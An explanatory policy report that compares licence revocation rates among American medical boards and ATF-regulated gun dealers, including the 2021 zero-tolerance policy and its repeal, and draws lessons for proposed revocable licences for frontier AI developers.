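# How often licensing regulators revoke licences, and what that implies for frontier AI

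## What a revocable licence is and why it is proposed for frontier AI

A licence is permission from a public body to do something that would be unlawful without it, and the holder keeps it only by meeting conditions. Doctors, gun dealers, nuclear plants, airlines and banks work under licences. The body that grants a licence can usually revoke it. Revocation removes operators who have proved dangerous, and the possibility of it may give the rest a reason to be careful.

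Since 2023 legislators, researchers and, for a time, the head of OpenAI have proposed revocable licences for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts only five to ten of these companies in the United States. The proposal rests on a comparison with older licensed trades, which have decades of records showing when regulators revoked licences and when they declined to. These records must be compared carefully because terms such as "suspension" and "certificate" often mean different things in different trades.

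### What counts as a licence

A permission is a licence if the activity is unlawful without it. Vermont's law on the professions, for example, reads "Practice without a license is unlawful" (Justia, *2020 Vermont Statutes*, 2020).

Certification fails that test. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently asked questions about data on certifications and licenses*, a certification comes from a non-governmental body and gives no legal authority to work. Some American states also issue certifications, but these protect only a title. If a state revokes one, the person may carry on doing the job, according to the National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022). Similarly, a frontier developer whose private auditor withdrew a safety certificate would be embarrassed and might lose customers, but it would be free to continue. Credential names can be misleading. A "certified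 nurse aide" in an American nursing home cannot do the work without the credential, so the National Governors Association counts it as a licence.

Registration requires a registrant to tell the government who it is and what it does before starting, without proving that it is competent. It can break the law by failing to register, but the registrar has no safety standard to hold it to. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how AI rules might move from notice to permission. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment for each, and eventually need approval before starting. The government could refuse or withdraw permission only at that last stage.

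Product approval is permission for one thing, such as a drug, a type of aircraft or a single AI model. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes "approval regulation" for AI, in which a company must demonstrate safety before it may develop or market a model, and uses the American regulators of aviation, medicines and nuclear power as templates. A drug company that loses approval for one medicine can still sell its others. Likewise, a developer that lost approval for one model could still work on the next, but if it lost its licence to train models at all, it could not. Losing the licence would be a far bigger loss, and it is what people usually have in mind when they call revocation a deterrent.

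American federal law does not make most of these distinctions. Under the *Administrative Procedure Act*, "license" includes a permit, certificate, approval, registration, charter "or other form of permission". If Congress called its AI permission a registration, the procedural rules that protect licensees would still apply.

### The ways of losing one

Suppose an invented laboratory, Northmoor, holds a five-year licence to train and run models above a certain scale.

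Inspectors find that Northmoor lets its newest model write and run code on the company's own servers with almost no monitoring. The regulator imposes a restriction that allows training to continue but forbids staff to use that model internally until monitoring is in place. Medical boards do the same when they bar a doctor from prescribing controlled drugs but let the doctor otherwise keep practising.

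A month later the regulator learns that someone is copying the model's weights to an outside server. Weights are the numbers from training that make up the model, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. The regulator orders Northmoor to stop everything that afternoon, before any hearing. This is a summary suspension, which the North Carolina Medical Board's *Medical board disciplinary terms and concepts* (2022) reserves for an immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare.

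After the hearing, where Northmoor gives its side, the regulator replaces the emergency order with an ordinary suspension, which bars the company from training until its security passes an outside test. A suspension can run for a fixed time or until the licensee meets conditions, and either way the licensee keeps the licence. The North Carolina Medical Board can also suspend a doctor and then "stay" the suspension, so that the doctor can keep working under certain terms. More commonly, "stay" means an order from a court or tribunal that stops a regulator's decision from taking effect while the licensee appeals.

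Northmoor might now fix its security and resume work. If it does not, it could surrender its licence before the investigation finishes. Regulators sometimes invite this. In North Carolina, the board may suggest surrender as an alternative to summary suspension, and it can still bring charges afterwards. Northmoor's regulator could instead let the five-year term run out and refuse a new one, which is called non-renewal. The Federation of State Medical Boards' *About Physician Discipline* groups refused renewals with refused first applications under "license denied".

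A licence can also end in revocation, when the regulator takes it away for cause and sets no date for its return. Revocation is not always permanent, since a North Carolina doctor may get a new licence after two years. Regulators have the same range of measures for companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, can issue notices of violation, impose civil penalties, and order changes to a licence's terms or suspend or revoke it.

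Surrender, non-renewal and revocation would all stop Northmoor's training, but only revocation would count towards the revocation rate, the most common statistic in this field. This rate is the number of revocations for cause in a year divided by the number of licences in force that year. A low rate may mean that the regulator is timid, that the worst licensees surrendered their licences first, or that most licensees behave well. Where the data are published, the conditional revocation rate is more informative. It is the share of licensees that lose their licence after the regulator finds them in serious violation, which is what a company considering a violation would want to know.

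### What a licence could cover

A frontier developer starts with computing power, its own or rented, in data centres that hold thousands of specialised chips. Training then turns a structure of random numbers into a working model over weeks or months. Staff test the model and use it internally, including for research towards its successor. Finally, the developer releases the model. Some developers keep the weights and sell access through a website or programming interface. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, after which the developer cannot recall the copies, even if ordered to.

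A government could require a licence at any of these points. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, gives an example in which Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need a development licence to train a model there and another licence to deploy it. A government could instead issue one licence before work begins, with conditions that apply throughout. Or it could license only deployment, but make that licence depend on how safely the company had trained the model.

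*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, acknowledges that licensing only deployment is closest to what other industries do. But this leaves a large gap. Thieves can steal a model before its release, and developers use models internally and with small groups of testers well before the public sees them. Some models may never go on general release, because the developer profits more by using them to create other products. If a company used its best model only internally, a regulator that licensed only deployment would have no licence to revoke. Some regulators already step in earlier. Experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and laboratories holding certain dangerous pathogens must register, follow handling rules and submit to inspection.

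A licensing regime must also define who needs a licence. One criterion in Nebraska's guidance on licensing occupations, which the National Governors Association quotes, is that the scope of practice be clearly distinguishable from that of related occupations. Medicine easily meets this criterion, but frontier AI may not. California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, set its threshold at models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That month OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but, in Ball and Ramakrishnan's judgement, almost certainly fell below the threshold. They would instead define coverage by company, for instance by annual spending on AI research. They take no position on whether those companies should need a licence, but defining coverage this way points towards licensing the company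 rather than the model, which would make revocation a heavier loss.

### Where the proposal came from

The idea entered American politics on 16 May 2023, at a hearing of a Senate judiciary subcommittee. The transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, records Senator Lindsey Graham proposing an agency that issues AI companies a licence "and can take it away". Graham asked whether the prospect of being "taken out of business" would not be an incentive to do things right. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed, and later in the hearing named such an agency as the first reform he would make, though he meant it for systems much more powerful than those then on sale. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, saw no need for a new agency. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a one-page framework, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S.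 AI Act* (2023). It would have made licences conditional on risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting, under an independent body with the power to audit. It does not mention revocation. In January 2024, Smith argued for requirements at every stage from hardware to deployment, and suggested that speed might be the regulator's most important attribute.

Altman's support for licensing did not last. Fortune (2025) reported that when he returned to the Senate in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Licensing was still being discussed in October 2026, when Adam Conner, writing in the legal publication Lawfare, described a federal framework that the government had not yet published as "de facto" licensing.

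### The argument from deterrence

Graham's question to Altman has a whole theory of regulation folded into it. Unfolded, it has five premises:

1. Losing the licence would hurt the developer badly.
2. The regulator would detect unsafe practice.
3. The regulator would then revoke the licence, and soon enough to matter.
4. The decision would survive in court.
5. Developers expect all this and change their conduct.

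If all five hold, the threat of revocation deters unsafe practice. Most of the rhetoric concerns the harm to the developer, and that is the premise that can do least by itself. A little arithmetic shows why. Let G be what a developer gains by cutting a corner, say a two-month lead over a rival, and let L be what it loses if its licence goes. Write d for the chance that the regulator detects the violation, r for the chance that it then revokes in time, and c for the chance that the revocation holds up in court. A developer that cares only about expected gains and losses, and faces no other penalty, will behave if

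d × r × c × L > G.

If each chance is 0.9, the product is about 0.73, and the threat works as long as L is at least 1.4 times G. If the regulator revokes in only one case out of fifty, while the chances for detection and the courts stay at 0.9, the product drops to about 0.016 and L must be more than 60 times G. These numbers are invented, and real companies also face fines and lawsuits. Still, because the chances multiply, high values for some cannot make up for a near-zero value for another.

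The argument for revocable licences can fail if regulators don't detect violations, and a skipped safety test leaves no visible sign. *Frontier AI Regulation* accepts that all administrative enforcement depends on adequate information, and suggests powers to demand documents, visit sites and require audits. Without such powers, a developer can skip a test and face no penalty.

A regulator that finds a violation still has to choose whether to revoke the licence, and the threat of revocation is credible when the developer expects the regulator to carry it out. Fines and negotiated promises are nearly always available and nearly always easier. *Frontier AI Regulation*, one of the early proposals, reserves its severest measures, including revocation, for "particularly egregious" cases, such as a company that repeatedly releases models that help cybercriminals do billions of dollars of damage,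 and ignores explicit instructions from the regulator. Shortening one round of testing would fall far short of that. Even a willing regulator can also act too late. If revocation takes three years and the training run takes six months, the developer will have its model long before the order arrives, and the weights may already be public.

A court can remove the threat of immediate closure without ruling against the regulator. If it stays the revocation of a developer's licence, the developer can keep working until the appeal ends, facing legal costs and some chance of closure later.

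The premise about expectations differs from the others because deterrence depends on what developers believe. A regulator that is ready to revoke licences might deter nobody if developers have looked at other industries and concluded that it is bluffing. A regulator that would never revoke might still frighten companies for years, but only until one of them tested it. With five to ten licensees watching one another, all of them would learn the result.

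Licensing would still serve a purpose if the threat of revocation failed to deter developers. A licence also lets a regulator reject an unfit applicant, monitor a company while it is still training a model, and stop a developer it already knows to be dangerous. *Frontier AI Regulation* relies more on prevention and visibility than on fear. But the regulator could no longer hope that the threat would keep developers compliant and make enforcement rarely necessary.

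The threat of revocation could still deter developers even if r is small, because L may be enormous. For a company whose entire value rests on its frontier models, even a two per cent chance of losing the right to build them could outweigh a few weeks' lead. But L and r may not be independent. A closure that would ruin the developer would probably also cut off its customers, among them hospitals, banks and government departments, which gives the regulator a strong reason to choose a lesser penalty. If so, the features that make revocation frightening also make it less likely, and we cannot work out from the inequality alone which effect is larger.

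## How often doctors and lawyers lose their licences

American medical boards have about 1.5 million licences in force, and a federal data bank has recorded the boards' actions against licence holders since 1990. Medicine is therefore a good trade for estimating r, the chance that a regulator revokes a licence once it has found a violation. But the estimate is easy to get wrong, because the rate of discipline depends on which actions one counts. Each year, boards discipline about 5 in every 1,000 American doctors by one count, fewer than 1 by another, and about 0.2 by a third.

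### How to count revocations

Take an invented state with 10,000 licensed doctors. In one year its board finds 40 of them in serious violation, revokes two licences, restricts 18 and reprimands the other 20 doctors. The revocation rate is 2 in 10,000, or 0.2 per 1,000. The conditional revocation rate is 2 in 40, or 5 per cent. The two are connected:

revocation rate = share of licensees found in serious violation × conditional revocation rate.

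Here the revocation rate is 4 per 1,000 × 5 per cent = 0.2 per 1,000. Suppose a less vigilant board in a neighbouring state also oversees 10,000 doctors, but finds only four violators and revokes the licences of two. Its revocation rate is also 0.2 per 1,000, but its conditional rate is 50 per cent. Comparing only the revocation rates would miss that a doctor who breaks the rules is ten times as likely to be caught in the first state, while one who is caught is ten times as likely to lose their licence in the second.

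Both rates leave out doctors who surrender their licences while under investigation. Suppose six more doctors under investigation by the first board do this, and the board would have revoked all six licences. The conditional rate should then have been 8 in 46, or 17 per cent, which is more than three times the published figure. The published figure therefore makes the board look more lenient than it is.

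Deciding which restrictions to count alongside revocations takes judgement. A surgeon barred from operating has lost most of a career, while a family doctor who may no longer prescribe opioids can carry on much as before. Counting every restriction groups the family doctor with people who can never practise again, but counting only revocations leaves out the surgeon.

Licences that lapse over unpaid fees can greatly inflate the revocation rate. If 50 doctors in the invented state retire or forget to renew, and a clerk records their lapsed licences as revocations, the rate rises from 0.2 to 5.2 per 1,000. The Federation of State Medical Boards classes action over an unpaid fee as administrative and non-punitive but still lists it among the categories of board action, so a total of "board actions" may include some unrelated to misconduct. Lapses can also hide misconduct, since a doctor who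 expects charges can let the licence run out.

### Public Citizen's count

Oshel and Steinbrook's *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, written for the consumer group Public Citizen, counts the serious disciplinary actions of 64 boards. There are more boards than states because 13 states have a separate board for osteopathic doctors, who hold a different medical degree. The figures come from the National Practitioner Data Bank. Boards must report disciplinary actions to it, hospitals must report restrictions on a doctor's right to work there, and insurers must report malpractice payments. Boards and hospitals can look up a doctor by name, but the public gets only an anonymised file.

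The study defines a serious action as one with a clear impact on a doctor's ability to practise. That covers revocations, but also suspensions, restrictions, refused renewals, surrenders during an investigation, and agreements to stop work until an investigation ends. The authors leave out probation because they consider most of its conditions unenforceable, such as having a chaperone at pelvic examinations. When a board takes several measures against a doctor at once, they count these as one action.

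Small changes to this definition change the results a good deal. The Los Angeles Times' *California lags behind most states in disciplining doctors, report finds* describes an older Public Citizen ranking that used Federation figures and also counted probation. In that ranking, California's board took 2.36 actions per 1,000 doctors. Under the current definition, the rate for the state's main board is 0.73. Part of the drop may be real, since the two counts are years apart, but it doesn't show that severity fell by two-thirds.

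The boards took 1,289 serious actions in 2021, 1,250 in 2022 and 1,196 in 2023. That is a yearly average of 0.81 for every 1,000 licensed doctors, a rate at which ten AI developers would face about one serious action a century. The average for 2019–2021 was 0.92. Oshel and Steinbrook present the change as a 12 per cent decline and say that they cannot separate out the effect of the pandemic. Their yearly figures suggest that it mattered. Serious actions fell from 1,493 in 2019 to 1,235 in 2020, the year the pandemic began, and stayed near that level through 2023. It is odd that they had not returned to the 2019 level by then.

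The study's denominator adds up the doctors each board licenses, so a doctor with licences in three states counts three times. The same misconduct can also count more than once. Within 24 hours of one board disciplining a doctor, the Federation alerts the other states where that doctor holds a licence, and each may bring its own action. The 0.81 is therefore a rate per licence, which differs a little from the chance that a given doctor faces serious action in a given year.

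### Whether the gaps come from the boards or the doctors

Ohio's board took 1.82 serious actions per 1,000 doctors a year, almost eleven times Indiana's rate of 0.17. Oshel and Steinbrook see no reason to think that doctors are worse in one state than in another, and conclude that all the differences between boards reflect how the boards perform.

For boards of this size, chance can't explain the differences between states. Indiana licenses about 32,000 doctors, and at Ohio's rate its board would have taken 58 serious actions a year, but it took about five. Changes within a state are even stronger evidence that the rates depend more on the boards than on the doctors. Kentucky's board had the highest rate in the country in 2017–2019, at 2.29 serious actions per 1,000 doctors, but its rate fell to 1.29 by 2021–2023. In Massachusetts the yearly average halved, from 38 to 19, between two periods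 that overlap by a year. Doctors in these states cannot have improved that much in so short a time.

The ranking means much less for small boards. A newer edition, covering 2023 to 2025, came out in November 2026. *Georgia medical board among weakest in nation* (Teegardin, 2026) reported that Alaska now ranks first, followed by Ohio and Alabama, with Georgia next to last and Indiana last again. Alaska ranked 15th in the previous edition, when it had 5,540 licensed doctors. Its board took two serious actions in 2022 and eight in 2023, so a few extra cases can move it to the top. Ohio has stayed near the top and Indiana near the bottom through several editions, which is better evidence that their boards really differ.

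Some gaps may come from record-keeping. Public Citizen's figures for Pennsylvania's main medical board fall from 30 serious actions in 2021 to 13 in 2022 and none in 2023, which Oshel and Steinbrook call "particularly alarming". But the Pennsylvania Department of State (2026) lists 61 revocations, suspensions and surrenders by the same board in 2021, 29 in 2022 and 33 in 2023. The board also licenses other professions, such as physician assistants, which could explain why Public Citizen's count was about half the state's in the first two years, but probably not why it fell to zero in the third. A failure to report seems more likely, although the Data Bank told Public Citizen that Pennsylvania's boards were complying with the rules. Outsiders can't check this by matching cases, because the conditions in the National Practitioner Data Bank's *Data Analysis Tool* (2026) require users of the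 public file to agree not to identify individual doctors.

Even where the board is responsible, it may not be lax. Boards differ in funding, size and the level of proof they need, so the Federation's yearly figures are better for following one state over time than for comparing states, according to I.M. Matters' *States' medical boards increased disciplinary actions in 2009* (2010). A legislature controls most of those things. Georgia diverts a significant part of doctors' licence fees to other uses, and lawmakers had largely ignored an earlier state audit that called for better funding, according to Teegardin, Robbins and Quinton's *Underfunded Georgia medical board does little to stop doctors* (2026). The board's director told Teegardin that staffing had not kept pace with cases and that the board would ask for 25 more positions. Leadership may count too. Wisconsin rose from 24th to 8th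 between two editions of the ranking. *Wisconsin receives top 10 ranking for protecting patients* (Wisconsin Department of Safety and Professional Services, 2023) credits the people appointed to the state's board, but this is weak evidence because the department is praising itself.

Oshel and Steinbrook suggest that good boards make better use of information. For $2.50 per doctor a year, a board can have the Data Bank send it every new report on its licensees within a day. In 2023, 32 boards had enrolled no doctors. They write that the few boards enrolling nearly all their doctors are, except for Wyoming's, among the twenty highest-ranked, but their table ranks Massachusetts 38th and Florida's osteopathic board 28th, and three of the others are too small to have a rank. Boards surely need to know about bad doctors to discipline them, but this comparison doesn't show that knowing about them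 leads to more discipline.

The paper is mostly right that differences among doctors don't explain the large gaps, but it is too quick to attribute them to the boards alone. Anyone who used a statute to predict how a new regulator would behave would have missed most of the difference between Ohio and Indiana.

### Revocations alone

MDLinx's *Top disciplinary actions taken by medical boards* gives the Federation's national figures for 2017, when only 264 of the boards' 8,813 actions, or 3 per cent, were licence revocations. Public Citizen's figures imply about 1.44 million licences in 2020. There were probably somewhat fewer in 2017, so the revocation rate was a little under 0.2 per 1,000, or about one licence in 5,000.

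Two states' own records give a rough check. Maryland revoked six doctors' licences in fiscal 2023, according to the Maryland Board of Physicians' *Annual Report 2023*. The state had about 34,000 licensed doctors, so its rate was also just under 0.2 per 1,000. Pennsylvania's board revoked 17 licences in the five years from 2021 to 2025. Even if all 17 belonged to doctors, the rate was about 0.06 per 1,000 a year.

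| Count | Yearly number | Licences | Rate per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious actions, all US boards, 2021–2023 (Oshel and Steinbrook) | 1,245 | about 1.54 million | 0.81 |
| Revocations, all US boards, 2017 (MDLinx) | 264 | about 1.44 million | 0.18 |
| Revocations, Maryland, fiscal 2023 (Maryland Board of Physicians) | 6 | 34,348 | 0.17 |
| Revocations, Pennsylvania's main board, 2021–2025 (Pennsylvania Department of State) | 3.4 | 55,824 | at most 0.06 |

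At the other extreme, *What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?* puts the share of doctors disciplined in any way at about 0.5 per cent a year, or 5 per 1,000. A newspaper could truthfully report any of these figures as the rate at which boards "discipline" doctors.

Over the same five years, Pennsylvania's board also accepted 108 licence surrenders, more than six for every revocation. Some of those licensees may have had no charges pending, but if most did, a count of revocations misses the usual way a Pennsylvania doctor in trouble leaves the profession. The state's 812 "disciplinary" entries include 143 decisions to give a licence back and two automatic suspensions over support orders.

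Few complaints lead to revocation. The Pennsylvania board closed 18,447 cases in those five years, about 1,100 for every licence it revoked. Maryland's board received 827 complaints in fiscal 2023 and revoked 11 licences across all the professions it regulates. Many complaints are unfounded or trivial, so these ratios don't measure how lenient the boards are.

Norway revokes doctors' licences more often than the United States does. *Medical malpractice in Norway* counts 269 revocations among 950 disciplinary actions against doctors from 2011 to 2018, or 28 per cent. The American share is 3 per cent, but comparing the two shares overstates the difference, because Norway's list has far fewer kinds of minor action. It is fairer to compare revocations by population. Norway has about five million people and revoked about 34 licences a year, which per head is about eight times the American figure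 for 2017. Norway also has more doctors per head, but that explains only part of the gap. The Norwegian list has no entry for surrender, so some of its revocations may be cases in which an American board would have let the doctor surrender the licence.

Lawyers lose their licences through disbarment, which in most American states is decided by the state's highest court. Counting disbarments raises the same problems. A lawyer facing charges can often resign or consent to disbarment, and states vary in how they record this. A lawyer who forgets to pay annual dues may receive an administrative suspension unrelated to misconduct. Many states also let a disbarred lawyer apply for readmission after some years. A disbarment rate comparable to the doctors' 0.2 per 1,000 would exclude suspensions for unpaid dues, show resignations under charges separately, and use the number of lawyers with active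 licences as its denominator.

### What boards do about doctors with bad records

Estimating r requires the conditional rate, but outsiders cannot see every violation a board finds. Researchers therefore start with doctors already flagged by someone else and look up what the board did.

Oshel and Steinbrook report that hospitals and similar bodies had restricted or removed the privileges of 17,054 doctors for more than 30 days. State boards had taken some action, if only a reprimand, against 51.8 per cent of them. The share was 54.1 per cent for the 933 doctors whose peers had judged them an immediate threat to health or safety. Boards therefore revoked the licences of at most about half of these doctors, and probably far fewer, because revocations are a small part of board actions.

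The share has risen a little over time. An earlier Public Citizen analysis found that boards had acted against 45 per cent of 10,672 doctors with hospital sanctions (Common Dreams, *New Public Citizen Study Questions Ability of State Medical Boards*, 2011). Few of the remaining doctors can have had cases still pending, since the records go back to 1990 and a Wisconsin case that ends in a formal order takes 13 months on average (Wisconsin Medical Examining Board, *2023 Medical Examining Board Annual Report*, 2024). The hospital figures may make the system look better than it is, because some hospitals, according to Oshel and Steinbrook, let a doctor resign just before an investigation opens, so the Data Bank never receives a report.

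Malpractice payments make the boards look worse than the hospital figures do. By the end of 2023, 9,837 doctors had five or more payments on record, more than well over 99 per cent of their colleagues had, and 75 per cent of them had never faced board action of any kind. The Federation replies that payments are an unreliable guide to competence, because they depend on specialty, location, years in practice and the type of patient, and because an insurer may settle a claim without consulting the doctor or establishing fault. A long-serving surgeon in a risky specialty could reach five payments without being dangerous. The records also miss some claims, because some settlements name only the hospital. According to *Cross-Sectional Analysis of the 1039 U.S. Physicians*, this may hide about 20 per cent of paid claims. It is hard to believe that three-quarters of these doctors were merely unlucky,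 but the hospital figures are better evidence, because in those cases a doctor's peers had reviewed the doctor's work and decided to limit it.

The boards' broader defence is that revocation is often the wrong remedy. The Federation argues that education or training can resolve some problems, and that a restriction or probation protects patients in the meantime. The kinds of cases boards handle lend this some support, since a doctor who keeps poor records, for example, can learn to keep better ones. *Medical Board Discipline of Physicians for Spreading Medical Misinformation* examined 3,128 disciplinary proceedings in the five most populous states. Negligence made up 28.7 per cent of the offences, poor record-keeping 14.9 per cent, inappropriate prescribing 13.5 per cent, criminal activity 9 per cent and inappropriate relations with patients 3 per cent. In North Carolina, 1,545 of the 3,938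 cases opened in 2025 were mainly about substandard care unrelated to prescribing, according to the North Carolina Medical Board's *2025 Annual Report*.

This is a good argument against judging boards by revocations alone, but Public Citizen's ranking counts restrictions the same as revocations, so a board that preferred restrictions would not rank lower. A preference for rehabilitation also doesn't explain why almost half of the doctors with hospital sanctions received no board action at all, not even an order to retrain. Confidential treatment for addiction might account for some of these doctors, but it is very unlikely to account for thousands.

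The defence is weakest when the misconduct is deliberate and a restriction depends on the doctor's honesty. Four patients of one obstetrician in Washington state complained of sexual misconduct between 2022 and 2024, but the state's medical commission didn't file charges until April 2025 (Hiruko, 2026, *An OB-GYN Was Repeatedly Accused of Sexual Misconduct*). At least 84 patients have sued over his care since the allegations became public. Washington's commission came ninth out of 54 in Public Citizen's 2021–2023 ranking, ahead of Indiana's.

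## How often gun dealers and drug suppliers lose their licences

Gun dealers in the United States hardly ever lost their licences before 2021, even though customers can do without a gun shop more easily than patients can do without a doctor. The country has about 46,000 licensed dealers, and a customer who finds one closed can usually drive to another. This suggests that the public's need for licensees is not the main thing holding regulators back. In 2021 the federal government ordered a crackdown, and the share of inspections ending in revocation rose about fourfold. It fell by half after the next administration ended the policy in 2025. The legal ground for revocation stayed the same throughout, so the episode is an unusually clean test of how far policy alone can change r.

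### Gun dealers before the crackdown

Anyone who sells guns as a business needs a licence from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), part of the Justice Department. ATF inspectors count a dealer's stock, check it against the dealer's records and read the forms that buyers fill in. If they find violations, ATF can issue a report, send a warning letter, summon the dealer to a warning conference or revoke the licence. It may revoke a licence only if the violation was wilful, meaning that the dealer knew the rule and either purposefully disregarded it or was plainly indifferent to it. A senior ATF lawyer told the department's auditors that this standard is not particularly high.

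Those auditors work for the department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG). Its *Audit of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives’ Risk-Based Inspection* (2023) covers 111,077 inspections between October 2010 and February 2022. ATF recommended revocation after 589 of them, or 0.53 per cent. In many of the others, inspectors found nothing wrong or found that the dealer had gone out of business. ATF recommended revocation in 1.6 per cent of the roughly 36,300 inspections that ended in a report of violations, a warning or a recommendation to revoke.

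Dealers who broke the most important rules also usually kept their licences. Inspectors cited 7,928 dealers for at least one of five violations: supplying a gun to someone barred from owning one, skipping a background check, falsifying records, ignoring a request to trace a gun, and refusing an inspection. ATF policy recommended revocation for all five, but the bureau sought it against 404 of these dealers, or 5 per cent. Inspectors cited 214 dealers in two or more inspections for supplying barred buyers, and the bureau recommended revocation for 15 of them.

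ATF can answer that not every violation is wilful and that some dealers correct their problems. One dealer introduced training and record checks after the employee responsible left. Honest mistakes could explain thousands of faulty forms, but they are unlikely to explain why some dealers supplied barred buyers again after being cited for it.

DOJ OIG also found ATF inconsistent. It compared three dealers at their first inspections: one had missed four background checks and got a warning letter, another had missed nine and got a warning conference, and the third had missed one and faced revocation. ATF was lenient, but its choice of penalty seems to have depended partly on the number of violations. By DOJ OIG's own figures, ATF recommended revocation for 1 per cent of dealers with one to three revocable violations and 14 per cent of those with ten or more. DOJ OIG nevertheless concluded that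 the number of violations made no substantial difference.

The Trace and USA TODAY analysed 1,924 inspections from 2015 to 2017 and estimated that inspectors found about 106 gun dealers a year who met the criteria for revocation. Managers reduced more than half of these cases to lesser penalties, usually warning conferences.

Many dealers also went years without an inspection. ATF aimed to inspect every dealer once every three years, but its *Industry Regulation* puts the share of licensees inspected at 14.5 per cent in 2019, the highest of the five years it covers, and at 5.8 per cent in 2020. DOJ OIG found 2,275 active licensees that had not been inspected for more than a decade. Dealers must keep their records for years, so a late inspection can still uncover an old violation, but only long after the guns have left the shop.

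### The 2021 policy and its repeal

In June 2021, with murders up by more than a third since 2019, the Biden administration announced a "zero tolerance" policy. Revocation had for years been the recommended penalty for a dealer who wilfully committed any of the five violations. Under the new policy, ATF would revoke the licence unless it found extraordinary circumstances that justified a warning conference instead.

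The table gives the results by fiscal year, which starts in October. "Found violations" means the inspection ended in a report of violations, a warning or a revocation. The figures from 2022 onwards come from successive editions of ATF's *Fact Sheet* (2023). ATF's earlier figures are republished in Orchid Advisors' *ATF Publishes 2021 Firearms Commerce Report* and *ATF Now Publishing Monthly Firearms Compliance Inspection Reports* (2021), and in FastBound's *Most Frequently Cited ATF Violations In 2021*. Both companies help dealers comply with the law. The 2019 revocation figure, from ProPublica, is for the calendar year. The 2021 revocation figure is an estimate, based on a report by The Trace (2024) that revocations tripled the following year.

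| Fiscal year | Inspections | Found violations | Revocations | Revocations per 100 inspections | Revocations per 100 that found violations | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 13,079 | – | under 50 | under 0.4 | – | Orchid Advisors, ProPublica |
| 2020 | 5,827 | – | 40 | 0.7 | – | Orchid Advisors |
| 2021 | 6,639 | about 1,600 | about 30 | 0.5 | 1.9 | FastBound, The Trace |
| 2022 | 6,979 | 2,074 | 90 | 1.3 | 4.3 | ATF |
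| 2023 | 8,689 | 2,534 | 170 | 2.0 | 6.7 | ATF |
| 2024 | 9,696 | 2,819 | 195 | 2.0 | 6.9 | ATF |
| 2025 | 8,472 | 2,860 | 83 | 1.0 | 2.9 | ATF |

Revocations rose more than sixfold between 2021 and 2024, partly because inspections rose by 46 per cent as they recovered from the pandemic. The share of inspections that ended in revocation is a better measure of the policy. It rose from about 0.5 per cent, close to the average since 2010, to 2 per cent.

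ATF's explosives figures help to rule out another explanation, that the bureau had become tougher on everyone. The gun policy did not apply to explosives licensees, though the same inspectors visit them. The number of explosives licences that ATF revoked or sought to revoke fell from 12 in 2022 to seven in 2023 and six in 2024.

The change looks even larger as a share of licences in force. About 50,000 of ATF's firearms licensees are collectors, whom it rarely inspects. Excluding collectors, the revocation rate rose from roughly 0.35 per 1,000 licences in 2021 to 2.5 in 2024. Gun dealers lost their licences about twice as often as American doctors in 2021 and about fourteen times as often in 2024.

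The odds of losing a licence rose more for dealers caught in one of the five violations than any of these averages suggests. Smoking Gun, an advocacy group, reports that ATF found such violations in 402 inspections in 2023, excluding cases that ATF excused as extraordinary. ATF revoked 181 licences that calendar year, according to ProPublica, so at most about 45 per cent of those inspections led to revocation. *Policy Ended by Trump Shuttered Dangerous Gun Dealers*, by Everytown, another advocacy group, counts more than 1,000 dealers with listed violations over the life of the policy, of whom 642 lost or surrendered their licences. The earlier figure of 5 per cent included dealers whom ATF would have excused and left out surrenders, so the true increase was smaller than these numbers imply, though still very large.

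The Justice Department repealed the policy in April 2025 (Reuters, *US Justice Department repeals Biden-era 'zero tolerance' policy for gun dealers*). ATF (2025) announced a replacement in May, removing the presumption of revocation and telling inspectors to weigh a dealer's intent, record and danger to the public. ATF's acting director said the old policy had punished dealers for simple mistakes, such as leaving their licence number off a form. Revocations fell from 183 in calendar year 2024 to 56 in 2025, according to ProPublica figures cited by Smoking Gun.

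ATF also had fewer inspectors, 722 in 2025, down from 857 the year before, and ordered them to spend some of their time on immigration. These changes can explain why there were fewer inspections, but not why the share ending in revocation halved. Warning conferences rose from 214 to 547 over the same two fiscal years, so ATF was probably warning some dealers whose licences it would previously have revoked.

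The crackdown may also have driven out dealers whose licences ATF never revoked, since a dealer who expects to lose a licence has a reason to surrender it first. About 15 per cent of gun inspections in each year from 2022 to 2024 ended with the licence surrendered or the dealer out of business, compared with 10 per cent in 2025. If the 2024 share had been that low, about 480 fewer dealers would have left that year, more than twice the number whose licences were revoked. Not all of that difference was due to the policy. Most small businesses that close do so for ordinary reasons, and the share for explosives licensees also fell in 2025, from 12 to 10 per cent.

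### Whether dealers became more careful

Violent crime fell while the policy was in force, but so many other things changed in those years that the policy's contribution is impossible to know, according to an article in Just Security, a law and policy journal. Timing also complicates the question, because trafficked guns typically turn up at crime scenes up to about three years after a shop sells them, according to ProPublica. A stricter policy in 2022 could therefore still be affecting crime in 2025.

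ATF's inspection figures allow a rough test of whether dealers complied more. The share of inspections that found no violations stayed between 53 and 55 per cent every year from 2022 to 2025. The same ten rules were broken most often in all four years, and violations of them averaged 18.1 per inspection in 2022, 17.5 in 2023, 16.0 in 2024 and 18.0 in 2025. This small fall and rise would be expected if dealers took more care under the strict policy and relaxed when it ended.

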